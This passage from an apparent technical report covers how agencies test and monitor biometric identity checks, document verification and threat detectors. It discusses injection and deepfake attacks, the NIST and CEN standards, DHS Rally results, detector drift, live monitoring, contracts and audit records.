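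PAD software still examines injected media. Temoshok and colleagues accept that this makes an attack harder, because the forgery has to pass as a live person as well as reach the server. They don't consider it sufficient, partly because some PAD software looks for the texture of paper or the glare of a screen, and an injected file may show neither. A random instruction, such as to turn the head, should defeat a recording made in advance, but it is less useful against software that puts the victim's face over the attacker's in real time.

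### What a test has to separate

A tester needs to find out whether the system can recognise media from a genuine sensor, whether it notices manipulation, and whether a normal-looking image can mislead the matcher. A single success rate would mix these up. An illustrative test plan that keeps them apart might look like this:

| What the tester submits | How it arrives | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
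| The applicant's own live face | Real camera | Nothing; a rejection is a false alarm |
| An unaltered recording of the victim | Injected | Sensor check or random instruction |
| A deepfake of the victim | Injected | Sensor check or manipulation check |
| A deepfake of the victim on a screen | Real camera | PAD or manipulation check |
| The attacker's face, subtly altered to score as the victim's | Injected | Sensor check, manipulation check or matcher |
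| The attacker's real face, with a genuine licence whose portrait blends two people | Real camera | Morph detection or matcher |

The unaltered recording is the purest test of the sensor check. Nobody has manipulated it, so a manipulation check has nothing to find.

Suppose the sensor check stops 90% of injected videos and the manipulation check stops 80% of the rest, so 2% get through. That average could mislead an agency, because an attacker who has worked out how to beat the sensor check will probably beat it every time and then face only the manipulation check, which lets through 20%. The tester should therefore also measure the manipulation check with the sensor check switched off.

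### The federal limits

SP 800-63A-4, the volume of NIST's guidelines on first identity checks, sets error limits for most parts of a remote check. NIST requires all the limits below for these checks, but for logins it only recommends the limits on false non-matches and presentation attacks.

| Part of the check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Face matching (1:1) | FMR of 1 in 10,000; FNMR of 1 in 100 |
| PAD | IAPAR below 7% |
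| Automated document check | Accepts at most 10% of fraudulent documents; rejects at most 10% of genuine ones |
| Detection of injected or forged media | None |

The document limits are loose. A provider could reject 10% of genuine documents and 1% of genuine faces, so if the errors were independent, about 11% of honest applicants would fail even if the liveness and forgery software made no mistakes. An attacker with ten different forged licences, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, would have a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

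Temoshok and colleagues calculate both rates only from the documents that a system processed, which can make a product look more accurate than it is. If software failed to read 300 of 1,000 genuine licences and rejected 63 of the other 700, its false rejection rate would be 9%, within the limit, even though it had failed to accept 363 genuine licences. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026) counts false acceptances per transaction instead. It also distinguishes between counterfeits and genuine documents that somebody has altered. A tester should report the two separately, because an altered birth date on a real licence leaves most of the security features intact.

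Providers must test document-checking software under conditions close to real use, cover every type of document they accept, and publish the results. If the software rejects all 29 forgeries in a test, the provider can claim with 95% confidence, by the exact version of the rule of three, that it accepts no more than 10% of forgeries. A provider that accepts licences from all 50 states and Washington DC would need 1,479 forgeries to support that claim for each of them, and more if the states have several designs in circulation. Independent testing is recommended but not required. These rules don't apply to cryptographic checks of a chip in the document, which don't depend on judging a photograph.

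The software must also capture the document live, check that the physical document is present, and compare any barcode or machine-readable text with the printed details. The comparison catches careless forgers, but someone who prints a new licence can make the barcode match the printed details.

### A duty to test without a pass mark

For injected and forged media, Temoshok and colleagues require controls that raise confidence in the sensor, such as detecting virtual cameras, emulators or jailbroken devices. Providers must also analyse all digital media from applicants for signs of manipulation. They must test the analysis software on genuine media and available attack examples to establish its expected false positive and false negative rates.

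Providers have to record which kinds of attack they tested and how often the software missed them, and share this on request with agencies that rely on the service. They don't have to publish it, although they do have to publish the results of their document tests. Temoshok and colleagues also recommend measures including manual review of automated decisions, cryptographic proof of which device took the picture, and a search for traces of known deepfake tools. In a video call, the provider's employee must make random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face, which may disrupt a face swap.

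A provider whose software missed 90% of deepfakes could apparently satisfy the testing rule by recording that rate and disclosing it on request. That is the best argument for a pass mark. An attacker will choose the weakest part of the check, so it is odd to limit the success rate of mask attacks to 7% and set no limit for injected video. A pass mark would also make it easier for agencies to refuse a poor product.

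A miss rate, however, depends heavily on the forgeries in the test. One product might miss 2% of deepfakes made with five old tools, while another misses 30% of those made with twenty tools, several released last month. The second product could easily be the better one. If vendors had to meet a fixed limit but could choose their own test material, they would have a reason to test on old forgeries. Sensor checks are even harder to summarize as a rate, because a single working bypass can let in any number of attackers.

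These objections apply to letting each provider choose its own examples. NIST or DHS could set a limit measured on a shared collection that vendors had not seen, refresh the collection at least once a year, and require a maximum false positive rate at the same threshold. The false positive rate matters because some honest people have jailbroken phones or use virtual cameras to blur their background, and ordinary phones now edit photographs heavily. Each result would show the collection's date and expire when the collection is refreshed. Until such a limit exists, an agency can write one into a contract.

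*DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that the department was extending its Remote Identity Validation Rally to both kinds of forgery. This may give DHS suitable material.

### How the European specification structures a test

ISO/IEC's general model shows nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system, and the PAD standard deals only with the first, the sensor. In November 2024 the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099 to cover the second, where an attacker replaces the captured sample before the software extracts the features it will compare. According to iTeh Standards' preview of the document, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, no national or international standard for such attacks existed at the time.

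CEN's specification separates the *injection attack method*, the means of getting media into the data path (such as a virtual camera), from the *injection attack instrument*, the media itself (such as a deepfake). It treats defences against each separately and in combination. This matches the distinction between sensor checks and manipulation checks. A laboratory that varied only the deepfakes would learn little about the sensor checks.

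The tests have different levels of difficulty, with metrics for the injection detector alone and for the whole system. The laboratory also rates the effort each attack takes, based on time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment, access to the product, access to the victim's biometrics, and how closely anyone scrutinises the attempt. Whether a product passes depends on the weaknesses the laboratory finds, whether it can exploit them, and how it rates the attacks.

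This approach is closer to how security testers assess smart cards than to how NIST measures matching errors. It suits the problem because a laboratory doesn't need thousands of trials to establish that an easy bypass exists. But whether a system passes depends on the testers' skill at finding a bypass, so two competent laboratories could reasonably reach different verdicts.

CEN rates the work of finding an attack (*identification*) separately from the work of using it against a target (*exploitation*). An expert might need six weeks to find a way around an app's defences and then sell a tool that lets anyone repeat the attack in ten minutes. For a benefits service with millions of possible victims, the exploitation rating is the better guide to the risk.

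A compliance test includes genuine users to check that the product recognises them correctly. It excludes presentation attacks, the implementation of cryptographic hardware, and injected media that the system rejects for poor quality. An agency therefore needs results from both presentation attack detection (PAD) and injection tests on the same version of the product.

CEN made the specification valid for an initial three years and arranged to ask its members after two whether it should become a full European standard. Those two years ended in November 2026. ISO and IEC have been preparing an international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 25456. Until they finish it, buyers outside Europe who want a standardised injection test will mostly have to specify the European one.

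### Certificates and deadlines

Vendors have begun to advertise their test results. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reported in October that IDEMIA Public Security had blocked every attack in a laboratory's injection test and joined a small group of face biometrics companies with confirmed compliance. Persona (2026), an American identity company, announced in November that its Android software had earned "High", the top rating under CEN/TS 18099. Identomat's iOS software has the same rating.

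The platform matters more here than for matching. Apple and Google restrict what one app can do to another, but a web page on a laptop generally has to accept whatever camera the computer provides. If a service has certified phone apps but also lets people apply through a browser, attackers will presumably use the browser.

In the United States, the Kantara Initiative certifies identity services against NIST's guidelines. It published its criteria for SP 800-63A-4 in March 2026 and those for the login volume later in the year, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The criteria cover injection detection, and Kantara's Gracie Liberman says they turn each of NIST's requirements "into things an assessor can check". An assessor can check that a provider has sensor controls and has recorded its miss rates, but NIST gives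 no figure to compare those rates with.

Certificates issued under the previous edition, which had no injection requirements, remain valid until the holder's next assessment, and assessments come every three years. A service that renewed under the old rules in early 2026 could keep its certificate until early 2029 without an assessor examining its injection defences. Agencies should check which edition a certificate refers to.

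Some European providers have less time. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reported that qualified trust service providers must have their biometrics tested by the end of 2026. EU countries approve these companies to provide services such as legally recognised electronic signatures. The tests follow rules from ETSI, another European standards body, and cover matching performance and resistance to presentation and injection attacks. The AI Act's high-risk biometric category excludes verification, so the signature rules are more demanding for these companies.

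### Forgeries from unfamiliar tools

If an attacker gets past the sensor check, the defence depends largely on software that recognises deepfakes. Developers train this software on forgeries from known tools, and it can learn the quirks of those tools instead of general features of forged faces. Splitting the data at random puts forgeries from the same tools in both the training and test sets, which repeats the mistake that inflated scores on intrusion datasets. Testers therefore have to keep all forgeries from some tools out of the training data and use them only for testing.

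In a harder test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) evaluated leading open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. The area under the curve, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine media, was 50% lower for video than on earlier benchmarks, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, so a detector that started near 1 and lost half its score would do no better than guessing. Commercial detectors and models retrained on part of the new material did better, but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

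Most of those clips came from social media, where compression and editing remove clues. An identity service has more control over how a picture is taken and can ask for a second one, so its detector may do better. But someone forging a selfie can practise against the service, while most of the people who made those clips weren't trying to fool a detector.

Microblink (2026), which makes document-checking software, advertises "100 percent deepfake detection in DHS-powered testing" but doesn't say how many deepfakes were tested or which tools made them. The claim may well be true, but a buyer would learn much more from the share detected for each tool, the age of the newest tool, and the false positive rate on ordinary selfies.

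### The Rally's document results

The document track of the 2025 Rally tested seven products. Singal (2026), in *Inside DHS’s RIVR*, describes the method as photographing genuine and counterfeit IDs with smartphones and measuring each product's errors independently. DHS's threshold was 10%, the same as the federal limit for document checks. These are the figures for four of the systems, compiled from Microblink's announcement and from Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*:

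| System | Fraudulent documents accepted | Genuine documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink (DVS 6) | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Incode (DVS 5) | 13.79% | 0.6% |
| Unnamed (DVS 3) | Just under 5.7% | Over 10% |
| Unnamed (DVS 4) | Over 10% | Over 97% |

The other three systems all accepted more than 10% of the fraudulent documents, and two of them also rejected more than 10% of the genuine ones. Only Microblink's product stayed within both limits. A provider using one of the other three could still publish a passing result from its own tests, since Temoshok and colleagues don't require independent testing.

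Incode's result is less bad than it looks, because the product rejected so few genuine documents that the company could set a stricter threshold. That might bring false acceptances below 10%, but checking this would require the full trade-off curve.

DVS 4 accepted fewer than 3% of genuine documents and more than 10% of fraudulent ones, so its approval at least tripled the odds that a document was fraudulent. Perhaps the product didn't recognise the licence designs in the test or applied an extreme setting. Either would be a good reason to test a product on local documents before buying it.

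The accounts differ on how varied the documents were. Biometric Update mentions IDs from Maryland and California, while Microblink reports more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington DC. Both could be right if most of the documents came from Maryland and California, but then the results would be a poor guide to how the products handle licences from other states. The fraudulent documents came through a collaboration with a DHS investigations laboratory, so they are more realistic than forgeries a vendor makes for its own test.

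Matching was much the easier task. Ten of the 16 systems in the selfie-matching track met the thresholds, and five met the goals.

### Morphs that match two people

A *morph* is a photograph that blends two faces. If somebody with a clean record applies for a passport with a morph of themselves and a wanted person, the authorities may issue a genuine passport that both can use. When the wanted person later takes a selfie, every check can work as designed and still accept them, because the camera is real, the face is live, the document is authentic and the portrait matches.

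A laboratory tests a matcher by blending photographs of many pairs of people into morphs and comparing each morph with new photographs of both contributors. The attack succeeds only if the morph matches both people at the threshold in use. If 1,000 morphs match the first contributor 900 times and the second 700 times, the number that match both could be anywhere from 600 to 700, so the tester has to check whether each morph matched both. A higher threshold stops more morphs but also rejects more honest people whose faces have changed since their passport photo.

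NIST tests software designed to detect morphs, and its 2025 guidance compares two approaches. Software that examines only the suspect photograph detected up to 100% of morphs at a false positive rate of 1% if it had been trained on the same morphing tool. With unfamiliar tools, detection could fall well below 40%. Software that also had a trustworthy photograph of the person was more consistent, and the best detected 72% to 90% of morphs across different tools.

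The second approach suits a border gate or a remote identity check, where a live picture is available, but a passport office that receives applications by post may have only the submitted photograph. Even the better detectors would give its staff many false alarms to review. If 100 of a million applications contained morphs, a detector that caught 90% of them at a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 morphs and about 10,000 honest applicants. Taking the photograph at the office would avoid most of the problem, but every applicant would need an appointment.

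### Images altered to mislead the matcher

An attacker can also alter a face image in ways that a person would hardly notice but that raise its similarity score with someone else's face. Researchers try the same kind of evasion attack on malware detectors, but here the attacker wants a match with one chosen person, which is usually harder than causing just any error.

An attacker can also make the changes physically. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterns on spectacle frames, and the network identified one researcher wearing a pair as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the video frames. The researchers had full knowledge of the network, which was small by current standards, so the result doesn't predict how often glasses would fool a commercial product. It does show that a sensor check can't rule out the attack, because the camera accurately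 recorded what was in front of it.

A sound test first measures how often the matcher accepts unaltered images of impostors, then how much the alteration raises that rate. If a matcher accepts none of 1,000 impostors with unaltered images but accepts 40 of them after an attacker has used 100 queries per person to alter the images, the accept rate under attack is 4%, which is 400 times the false match rate that NIST allows. The altered images should go through the same resizing and compression as a real selfie, because these steps can destroy small changes. The tester also has to state whether the liveness and manipulation checks were running.

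The British government has published a case study by the company Advai, *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks*. Advai attacked a face verification system with fake images and with changes to the numerical features the model uses. The case study criticises the usual practice of measuring only the accuracy of such systems on unaltered images. The attacks showed that beards, glasses and sex-related features influenced the model too strongly, and Advai recommended more varied training data.

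That finding is a reasonable argument for adversarial tests even where nobody expects an attack, because a feature an attacker can exploit may also cause errors for honest users. The study is otherwise hard to use as evidence. Advai describes its own service, gives no success rates and doesn't say what it assumed an attacker would know. It produced a comparative rating to help non-technical buyers choose a supplier, but a buyer would also need the number of attempts behind the rating and the accept rate at the threshold the service uses. Advai warns that its attacks may not cover every real situation and that the system may need to be re-evaluated continually as methods change.

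## Measuring performance after deployment

Every test described so far measures one version of a system, under conditions and attacks that the testers chose. The result becomes less reliable as the system, conditions or attacks change. *Drift* is a change over time in the data or threats that makes earlier test results misleading.

Some drift comes from outside the agency. Attackers write new malware and forgery tools. An office moves its files to a cloud service, and its ordinary traffic no longer resembles the test traffic. People buy phones with different cameras, and their faces age while the photo on record stays the same. The National Academies committee adds that dirt on a sensor can slowly degrade a model, and that an update to the sensor's software can shift the data.

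Other changes come from the vendor or the agency itself. A vendor may replace the model, or an administrator may raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. These changes happen on a specific date, so the agency can repeat its test after each one, but it has to actively look for gradual changes.

### How quickly detectors decay

The random train-test splits that inflate scores on intrusion datasets also hide decay, because they mix old and new examples. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They set three rules for a realistic test:

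- every app in the training data is older than every app in the test;
- the malicious and harmless apps in each test period date from the same period, so that a classifier can't score well just by telling old apps from new ones;
- the share of malware in the test matches its share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

They trained detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them on apps from the next 24 months. DREBIN, the malware classifier that Pierazzi and colleagues later evaded, had an F1 score of 0.91 when the data was shuffled and 0.58 when it was kept in time order. For MaMaDroid, another well-known detector, the scores were 0.83 and 0.32.

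To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues take the area under the curve of monthly scores *f*₁ to *f*ₙ:

AUT = [1/(*n* − 1)] × Σ (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁)/2, for *k* from 1 to *n* − 1

A detector that stays perfect scores 1. Over the 24 months, a deep-learning detector scored 0.64 and DREBIN scored 0.58, although DREBIN did better for the first few months. An agency that retrains its detector every quarter might therefore prefer DREBIN, so it should ask a vendor for the monthly scores as well as the average.

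The same problem affects other kinds of classifier. *SEROA* (2026) tested three models that identify which online service a stream of encrypted traffic belongs to, and reported F1 scores above 90% with shuffled data and about 75% with data in time order. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a dataset collected at a single moment can't reveal drift, however researchers split it.

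More recent studies cover longer periods. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. *DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026) studied detectors of the throwaway domain names that botnets generate so infected machines can still reach their controllers after defenders block some addresses. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) compared detectors on recordings of real internet traffic.

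| Detector and measure | Recent training data | Old training data |
|---|---|---|
| Android malware: share missed (Haque and colleagues) | Under 2% | 51% in 2016–17 and 64% in 2018–25, after training on 2013–14 |
| Botnet domains: false positive rate of two detectors (Lee and colleagues) | About 4% in 2020 | 11–12% in 2025, after training on 2017–19 |
| Network attacks, random forest: area under the curve (Schraven and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.61 in 2021, after training on 2011 |
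| Network attacks, neural network: area under the curve (Schraven and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.79 in 2021, after training on 2011 |

Few agencies would leave a detector untouched for ten years, so the 51% in the first row is more relevant than the 64%. Haque and colleagues found that the decline was uneven, with a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017, a partial recovery in 2019–2022 and another drop from 2023 to 2024. The false positive rate stayed below 3% throughout, so analysts would not have noticed the decline through extra false alarms.

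In the botnet study, the false positive rate of Lee and colleagues' own detector rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 9.6% in 2025, with most of the increase in 2024. The share of malicious domains it missed rose less, from 4.0% to 6.7%. They attribute the rise in false positives to new ways of naming legitimate websites. Part of the 2024 increase may come from the sample, because they collected 15.6 million entries from lists of popular sites for 2022 and only 1.9 million for 2024. Detectors retrained on 2023 data started with low error rates but deteriorated within a year or two.

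Performance falls faster for some kinds of threat than for others. The extended *TESSERACT* study (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) found less drift in Windows and PDF malware than in Android malware. *ADAPT* (2025) also found larger losses for Android, including sharp falls in single months, such as March 2021, that an annual average could hide.

Thresholds can go out of date much sooner than models. Zaro set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate and measured 1.4% to 1.6% on later traffic from the same five days of recordings. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports a proportionally larger shift, with a threshold set for 0.1% false positives producing 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. The area under the curve barely changed, so the classifier was still ranking threats above harmless cases about as well as before, but its threshold was out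 of date.

Moving a threshold takes much less work than retraining a model. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector for industrial control systems that was trained on 2015 data and raised three or four false alarms an hour on 2017 data. Recalibrating it with newer data extended its useful life without retraining. Recalibration wouldn't fix the random forest in the table, because it had largely stopped ranking attacks above normal traffic.

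Regular updates don't guarantee good performance either. *CITADEL* (2025) reports that an earlier malware detector, designed to keep learning from newly labelled apps, increasingly flagged harmless apps as malware after 2017. Its miss rate fell to almost zero, so an agency that tracked only missed malware would have concluded that the detector was working very well.

The accuracy of face matching probably declines more slowly than that of malware detectors, because faces change over years and people don't alter them to defeat a matcher. Liveness and deepfake checks must handle attackers who adapt, so their test results should become outdated at a rate closer to a malware detector's.

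### Errors that leave no label

An agency running a live system sees only some of the system's errors. Suppose that 100,000 genuine users log in to a benefits service in a month and 100 attackers try to log in with fakes. With a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 2%, the system rejects 2,000 genuine users, and some of them call the help desk. If seven attackers get in, their logins look to staff like any other successful logins. The victims may find out months later, when a payment goes missing, or they may never find out.

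Managers who hear from locked-out users but not from undetected impostors have a reason to loosen the authentication threshold. Analysts similarly complain about false alarms but not about intrusions they never saw. An agency that responds only to complaints will therefore tend to reduce false rejections and false alarms while missing more impostors and intrusions.

Missing labels can also damage the next version of a detector. If an agency treats every event without an alarm as harmless, intrusions the detector missed enter the training data labeled as normal traffic.

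### What each kind of monitoring can estimate

Federal agencies must monitor high-impact AI, but OMB doesn't prescribe a method. The main options estimate different things:

| Method | What it can estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Results of investigations | Precision, and a minimum number of misses | Misses that nobody discovers |
| Random checks of events that raised no alarm | Miss rate, if threats are common enough | Threats that reviewers can't recognise |
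| Planted test cases | Detection rate for those cases | Attacks that testers didn't think of |
| A new version run silently beside the old | Difference in errors between the versions | Errors that both make |
| Alarms on changes in scores | Whether the scores have shifted | Whether accuracy has changed, and why |

Investigations are the easiest source of labels, but the labels can arrive late. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts on a new file take about a year to settle. An agency can keep a sample of the files its detector passed and check them against later verdicts, but this would measure how the detector performed about a year earlier.

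Randomly checking unflagged events avoids relying on chance discoveries of missed threats, but it works badly when threats are rare. On the earlier example network, with ten threats among a million daily events, a detector whose detection rate had fallen to 50% would miss five threats a day. Analysts who examined 10,000 unflagged events at random would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one of them.

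Evaluators can improve their odds of finding missed threats by concentrating on events that scored just below the threshold. For example, they might examine the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged events and a random 1,000 of the other 998,000. Each threat found in the first group would count once in the estimate of missed threats, and each found in the second would count 998 times. This weighting avoids bias, but a single threat found in the second group would raise the estimate by 998.

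Reviewers can examine a random sample of logins that a face check accepted. If they find no impostors among 3,000, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of accepted logins came from impostors. This assumes that reviewers would recognise an impostor, but a good deepfake might fool them too. The percentage also depends on how many impostors tried to log in, so it isn't a false match rate.

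An agency can test a new version silently by having the old and new versions score the same live events while only the old version's decisions take effect. To compare how many errors the two make, investigators need to examine only the events on which they disagree, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong. If they disagree on 400 events and the new version is right about 300, it makes 200 fewer errors overall. The agency still won't know how many attacks both versions missed.

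Monitoring the scores requires no labels. Canale advises watching the alert rate, which is good for detecting a rise in false positives because almost all alarms are false when threats are rare. On the example network, an increase in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.35% would raise the daily total from about 1,000 alarms to 3,500. But if the detection rate fell from 99% to 50%, the total would drop by only about five, and chance commonly moves it by 30. The alert rate would therefore have given almost no warning of the kind of decay Haque and colleagues measured.

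The National Academies committee recommends testing the monitor itself by making the model fail on purpose, with a simulated backdoor attack, and checking that the monitor detects the failure.

### Planting threats in live systems

Testers can measure a detection rate even when real threats are rare, because they know which test cases they planted. Airport security has long used *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that many countries require it and airports also use it to identify screeners who perform poorly.

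Some projected images look unrealistic, which could make them easier to spot than a real weapon. Britain's Department for Transport publishes a list of approved image libraries. Using these should make results easier to compare between airports, but screeners may come to recognise images they see repeatedly. The results also have to reach someone who can use them. GAO found that individual US airports weren't sending complete results to the national database of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which issued new procedures in October 2016.

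Threat image projection tests the screener, but it doesn't test the automatic detection software if the false weapon appears only on the screener's display, because the software never analyses it. To test the software, an agency has to insert the false weapon before the software analyses the image, or send a real bag containing a test object through the machine.

An agency can continue the unannounced simulated attacks that helped it choose a network threat detector after the detector is in service. To test a face check, volunteers can try to enter each other's accounts, first with their own faces and then with fakes. If a detector catches 180 of 200 planted cases and the cases are independent, its true detection rate for such cases is plausibly between about 85% and 94%.

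Explosives detectors are harder to test in service. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that TSA certified machines before sending them to airports and screeners calibrated them regularly, but calibration showed only that a machine was minimally operational. When DHS tested a sample of airport machines in 2015 and 2016, some explosives trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners no longer met detection requirements.

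TSA can't use live or simulated explosives in airports, so it measures parts of the detection process instead, such as image quality. This is reasonable only if poor image quality reliably predicts missed explosives. According to HSToday, GAO criticised TSA for relying on a manufacturer's test kit for CT scanners without validating it as a substitute for measuring the probability of detection.

In February 2026, TSA told GAO that it had carried out an image quality test on body scanners and a plan to measure deterioration in CT scanners. GAO had not yet assessed the results. Testers could validate such a test by comparing machines that produce good images with machines that produce degraded ones in a laboratory, where they can use live explosives.

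### How many attempts a monitor needs

Suppose an agency wants to know whether its face check's FNMR has risen from 2% to 4%. It compares two periods, and accepts a 5% chance of declaring a change when there is none. It also wants an 80% chance of noticing the increase if it is real, which statisticians call 80% *power*. The number of genuine attempts it needs in each period is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

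The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.04:

*n* = 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

The agency would expect about 23 rejections in the first period and 46 in the second. A busy service could collect 1,140 attempts in minutes, but it needs that many from each group it monitors separately, or 6,840 per period for six groups. If the smallest group made only 2% of attempts, the service would have to wait for 57,000 attempts to get 1,140 from that group.

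Testing six groups also produces more false warnings. If nothing had changed, the agency would have about a 26% chance of declaring a change in at least one group. Dividing the 5% significance level by six reduces that chance to about 5%, but the agency then needs about 1,760 attempts per group.

These figures assume independent attempts by people known to be genuine. In live data, one user with a broken camera can account for many rejections. Some rejected users will be impostors, so a wave of attacks could look like a rise in FNMR. Measuring FNMR on a panel of known volunteers avoids counting impostors.

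Increases in false matches take far more data to detect. Detecting a rise in the FMR from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, with the same power, takes about 235,000 impostor comparisons in each period. If privacy rules allow, the agency can generate them by comparing new selfies with strangers' stored photos, but it would need more than 235,000 because the same faces would recur.

### When to repeat the full test

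An agency should test a new model, threshold or camera before it goes into service. Repeating every laboratory trial for each minor update would be impractical, so the agency can automatically rerun a fixed set of stored cases instead. A new model, an unexpected change in the results or a warning from live monitoring should trigger the full test.

Reviews at fixed intervals catch changes that these triggers miss. TSA's policy, updated in December 2023, plans reviews of its screening technologies every two to three years, although managers can choose another interval if they justify it. That seems too slow for an Android malware detector that isn't retrained, because the ones Haque and colleagues tested missed about half of all malware within two to four years. The interval is easier to defend for a face matcher if every new model has its own test.

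Threats can change faster than an agency can update its screening technology. TSA's 2015 procedures called for an annual assessment of emerging threats, but a senior official told GAO that the agency had stopped doing these assessments because relevant threats now emerged more often and it processed intelligence continuously. In August 2019, TSA's fully deployed screening machines met detection standards approved in 2012 or earlier. Developing and deploying technology for a new standard took two to seven years. While an agency waits for new technology, a failed retest of its current machines can show where it needs extra searches.

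### Whether annual certification is too slow

Biometric Update's *If AI changes identity fraud every month, how does the industry know*, an opinion piece from July 2026, argues that most certification is too slow for attacks made with AI. In its hypothetical example, a product passes an independent evaluation in January. By April, people have discovered new document and injection attacks, and a free AI model has made deepfakes more convincing. By June, fraudsters have automated many of these techniques, but customers still rely on the January result. The piece calls for governments, vendors and laboratories to keep adding new attacks to shared test collections.

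The timeline is hypothetical, and the piece gives no figures on how often certified products fail within a year. The argument is still plausible for injection and deepfake tests, since detectors often do much worse on forgeries made with unfamiliar tools. It is weaker for matching accuracy, because honest users' faces change little in a few months.

Constant testing would be expensive. The FIDO Alliance's liveness test takes 2,100 transactions, so running it monthly would take more than 25,000 a year for each product. Results would also be harder to compare. If a product accepted 4% of fakes in March and 9% of a new collection in April, the cause could be a worse product or better fakes. Testers can tell which by retesting with some of the old fakes and running the previous version of the product on the new ones.

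Frequent tests also give vendors more chances to game the results. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of its software, each with a true rate of accepting 5% of fakes, and the laboratory tries 400 independent attacks on each. By luck alone, the best version would typically appear to accept about 3%. Limiting the number of entries, as NIST does for face recognition, reduces this advantage, and so does keeping the newest attacks secret until the test.

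A sensible compromise is a full test each year, with a small monthly test of new attacks. The monthly test can be small because one successful attack is enough to justify further investigation, without a precise error rate. Twenty independent attempts have a 95% chance of exposing an attack that succeeds 14% of the time. A certificate should name the software version and lapse when the vendor replaces the model, even if the year isn't over.

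### What a contract must secure

An agency can do little of this without the vendor's cooperation, so it should settle the terms before buying. The contract should give it:

- advance notice of every change to the model, threshold or liveness software, with a version number the agency can check;
- the right to delay an update or return to the previous version, which the vendor keeps available for side-by-side tests;
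- a test copy that behaves like the live service;
- the numerical scores as well as the decisions, and control over the threshold;
- written permission for the agency or an outside laboratory to attack the system, and to share the results with other agencies;
- a ban on training the product on the agency's test cases;
- deadlines for fixing serious weaknesses, and the right to leave if the vendor misses them.

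An agency needs the scores because, with only "match" or "no match", it can't measure the effect of another threshold or notice that scores are drifting towards the current one. The contract should also state who pays for retests. A vendor that has to pay for one after each major update has a reason to release fewer updates. This could delay urgent security fixes, so those may need separate terms.

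An agency using a cloud service may not notice when the vendor changes the model. It can check by submitting the same few hundred images to the service's test copy every day. If the software normally gives identical images identical scores, a change in those scores means the vendor has altered something and earlier test results may no longer apply.

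## Records and independent audit of live systems

An agency that monitors its own system is judging its own work. An *audit* uses records the operator can't alter without detection to check whether the system ran as approved and whether staff found and dealt with its errors. The auditor may be a regulator, an inspector general or an outside laboratory. Auditors can examine only what the system recorded at the time.

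### Automatic checks and later review

Part of an audit can happen in real time, with separate software comparing the system's settings with the approved ones at each decision. The software can warn a supervisor if the model version is unapproved, someone has changed the threshold or the watchlist is out of date. These checks are easy to run and cover every decision, but they can't establish whether a match was correct. A person has to determine that from other evidence, often weeks later.

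The agency has to decide in advance what happens when a check fails. If a face match was made at an unapproved threshold, the agency can withhold the result while an officer checks the person's documents. An intrusion detector found using an unapproved threshold should keep running while someone investigates, because stopping it would leave the network unmonitored.

### What a record needs

This section uses two invented cases. In the first, police stop a man after a camera match, and he denies being the person on their watchlist. In the second, an intruder with a stolen administrator's password copies a database at night, and nobody notices for two months.

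| Field | Disputed match | Missed intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:32, which locates the video | 02:10, during the nightly backup |
| Model version | Approved | Approved |
| Threshold | 0.64, as approved | 0.80, raised from 0.70 three weeks earlier |
| Score | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Input quality | Poor; half the face in shadow | Good; no missing traffic |
| Reference database | That morning's watchlist, with a nine-year-old photo | Previous day's list of known threats |
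| Alarm | Yes | No |
| Operator's action | Stopped the man four seconds later | None |
| Eventual outcome | Released after showing a passport | Data found on sale |

The face matcher ran as approved, but it was comparing a poor image with an old photo, and the score only just passed the threshold. Four seconds is very little time for an officer to compare the two faces. In the other case, the detector would have raised an alarm at its old threshold. Without a record of the score and threshold, investigators might blame the model and replace it, when the fault was the decision to raise the threshold.

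Investigators can work this out only if the detector also records events that raise no alarm. A million events a day, at 200 bytes each, would take up only 200 megabytes of storage.

The outcome of a dispute can depend on such details. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* describes the case of Shaun Thompson, whom London police stopped for about 30 minutes after a match that he disputes.

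### Logs that reveal tampering

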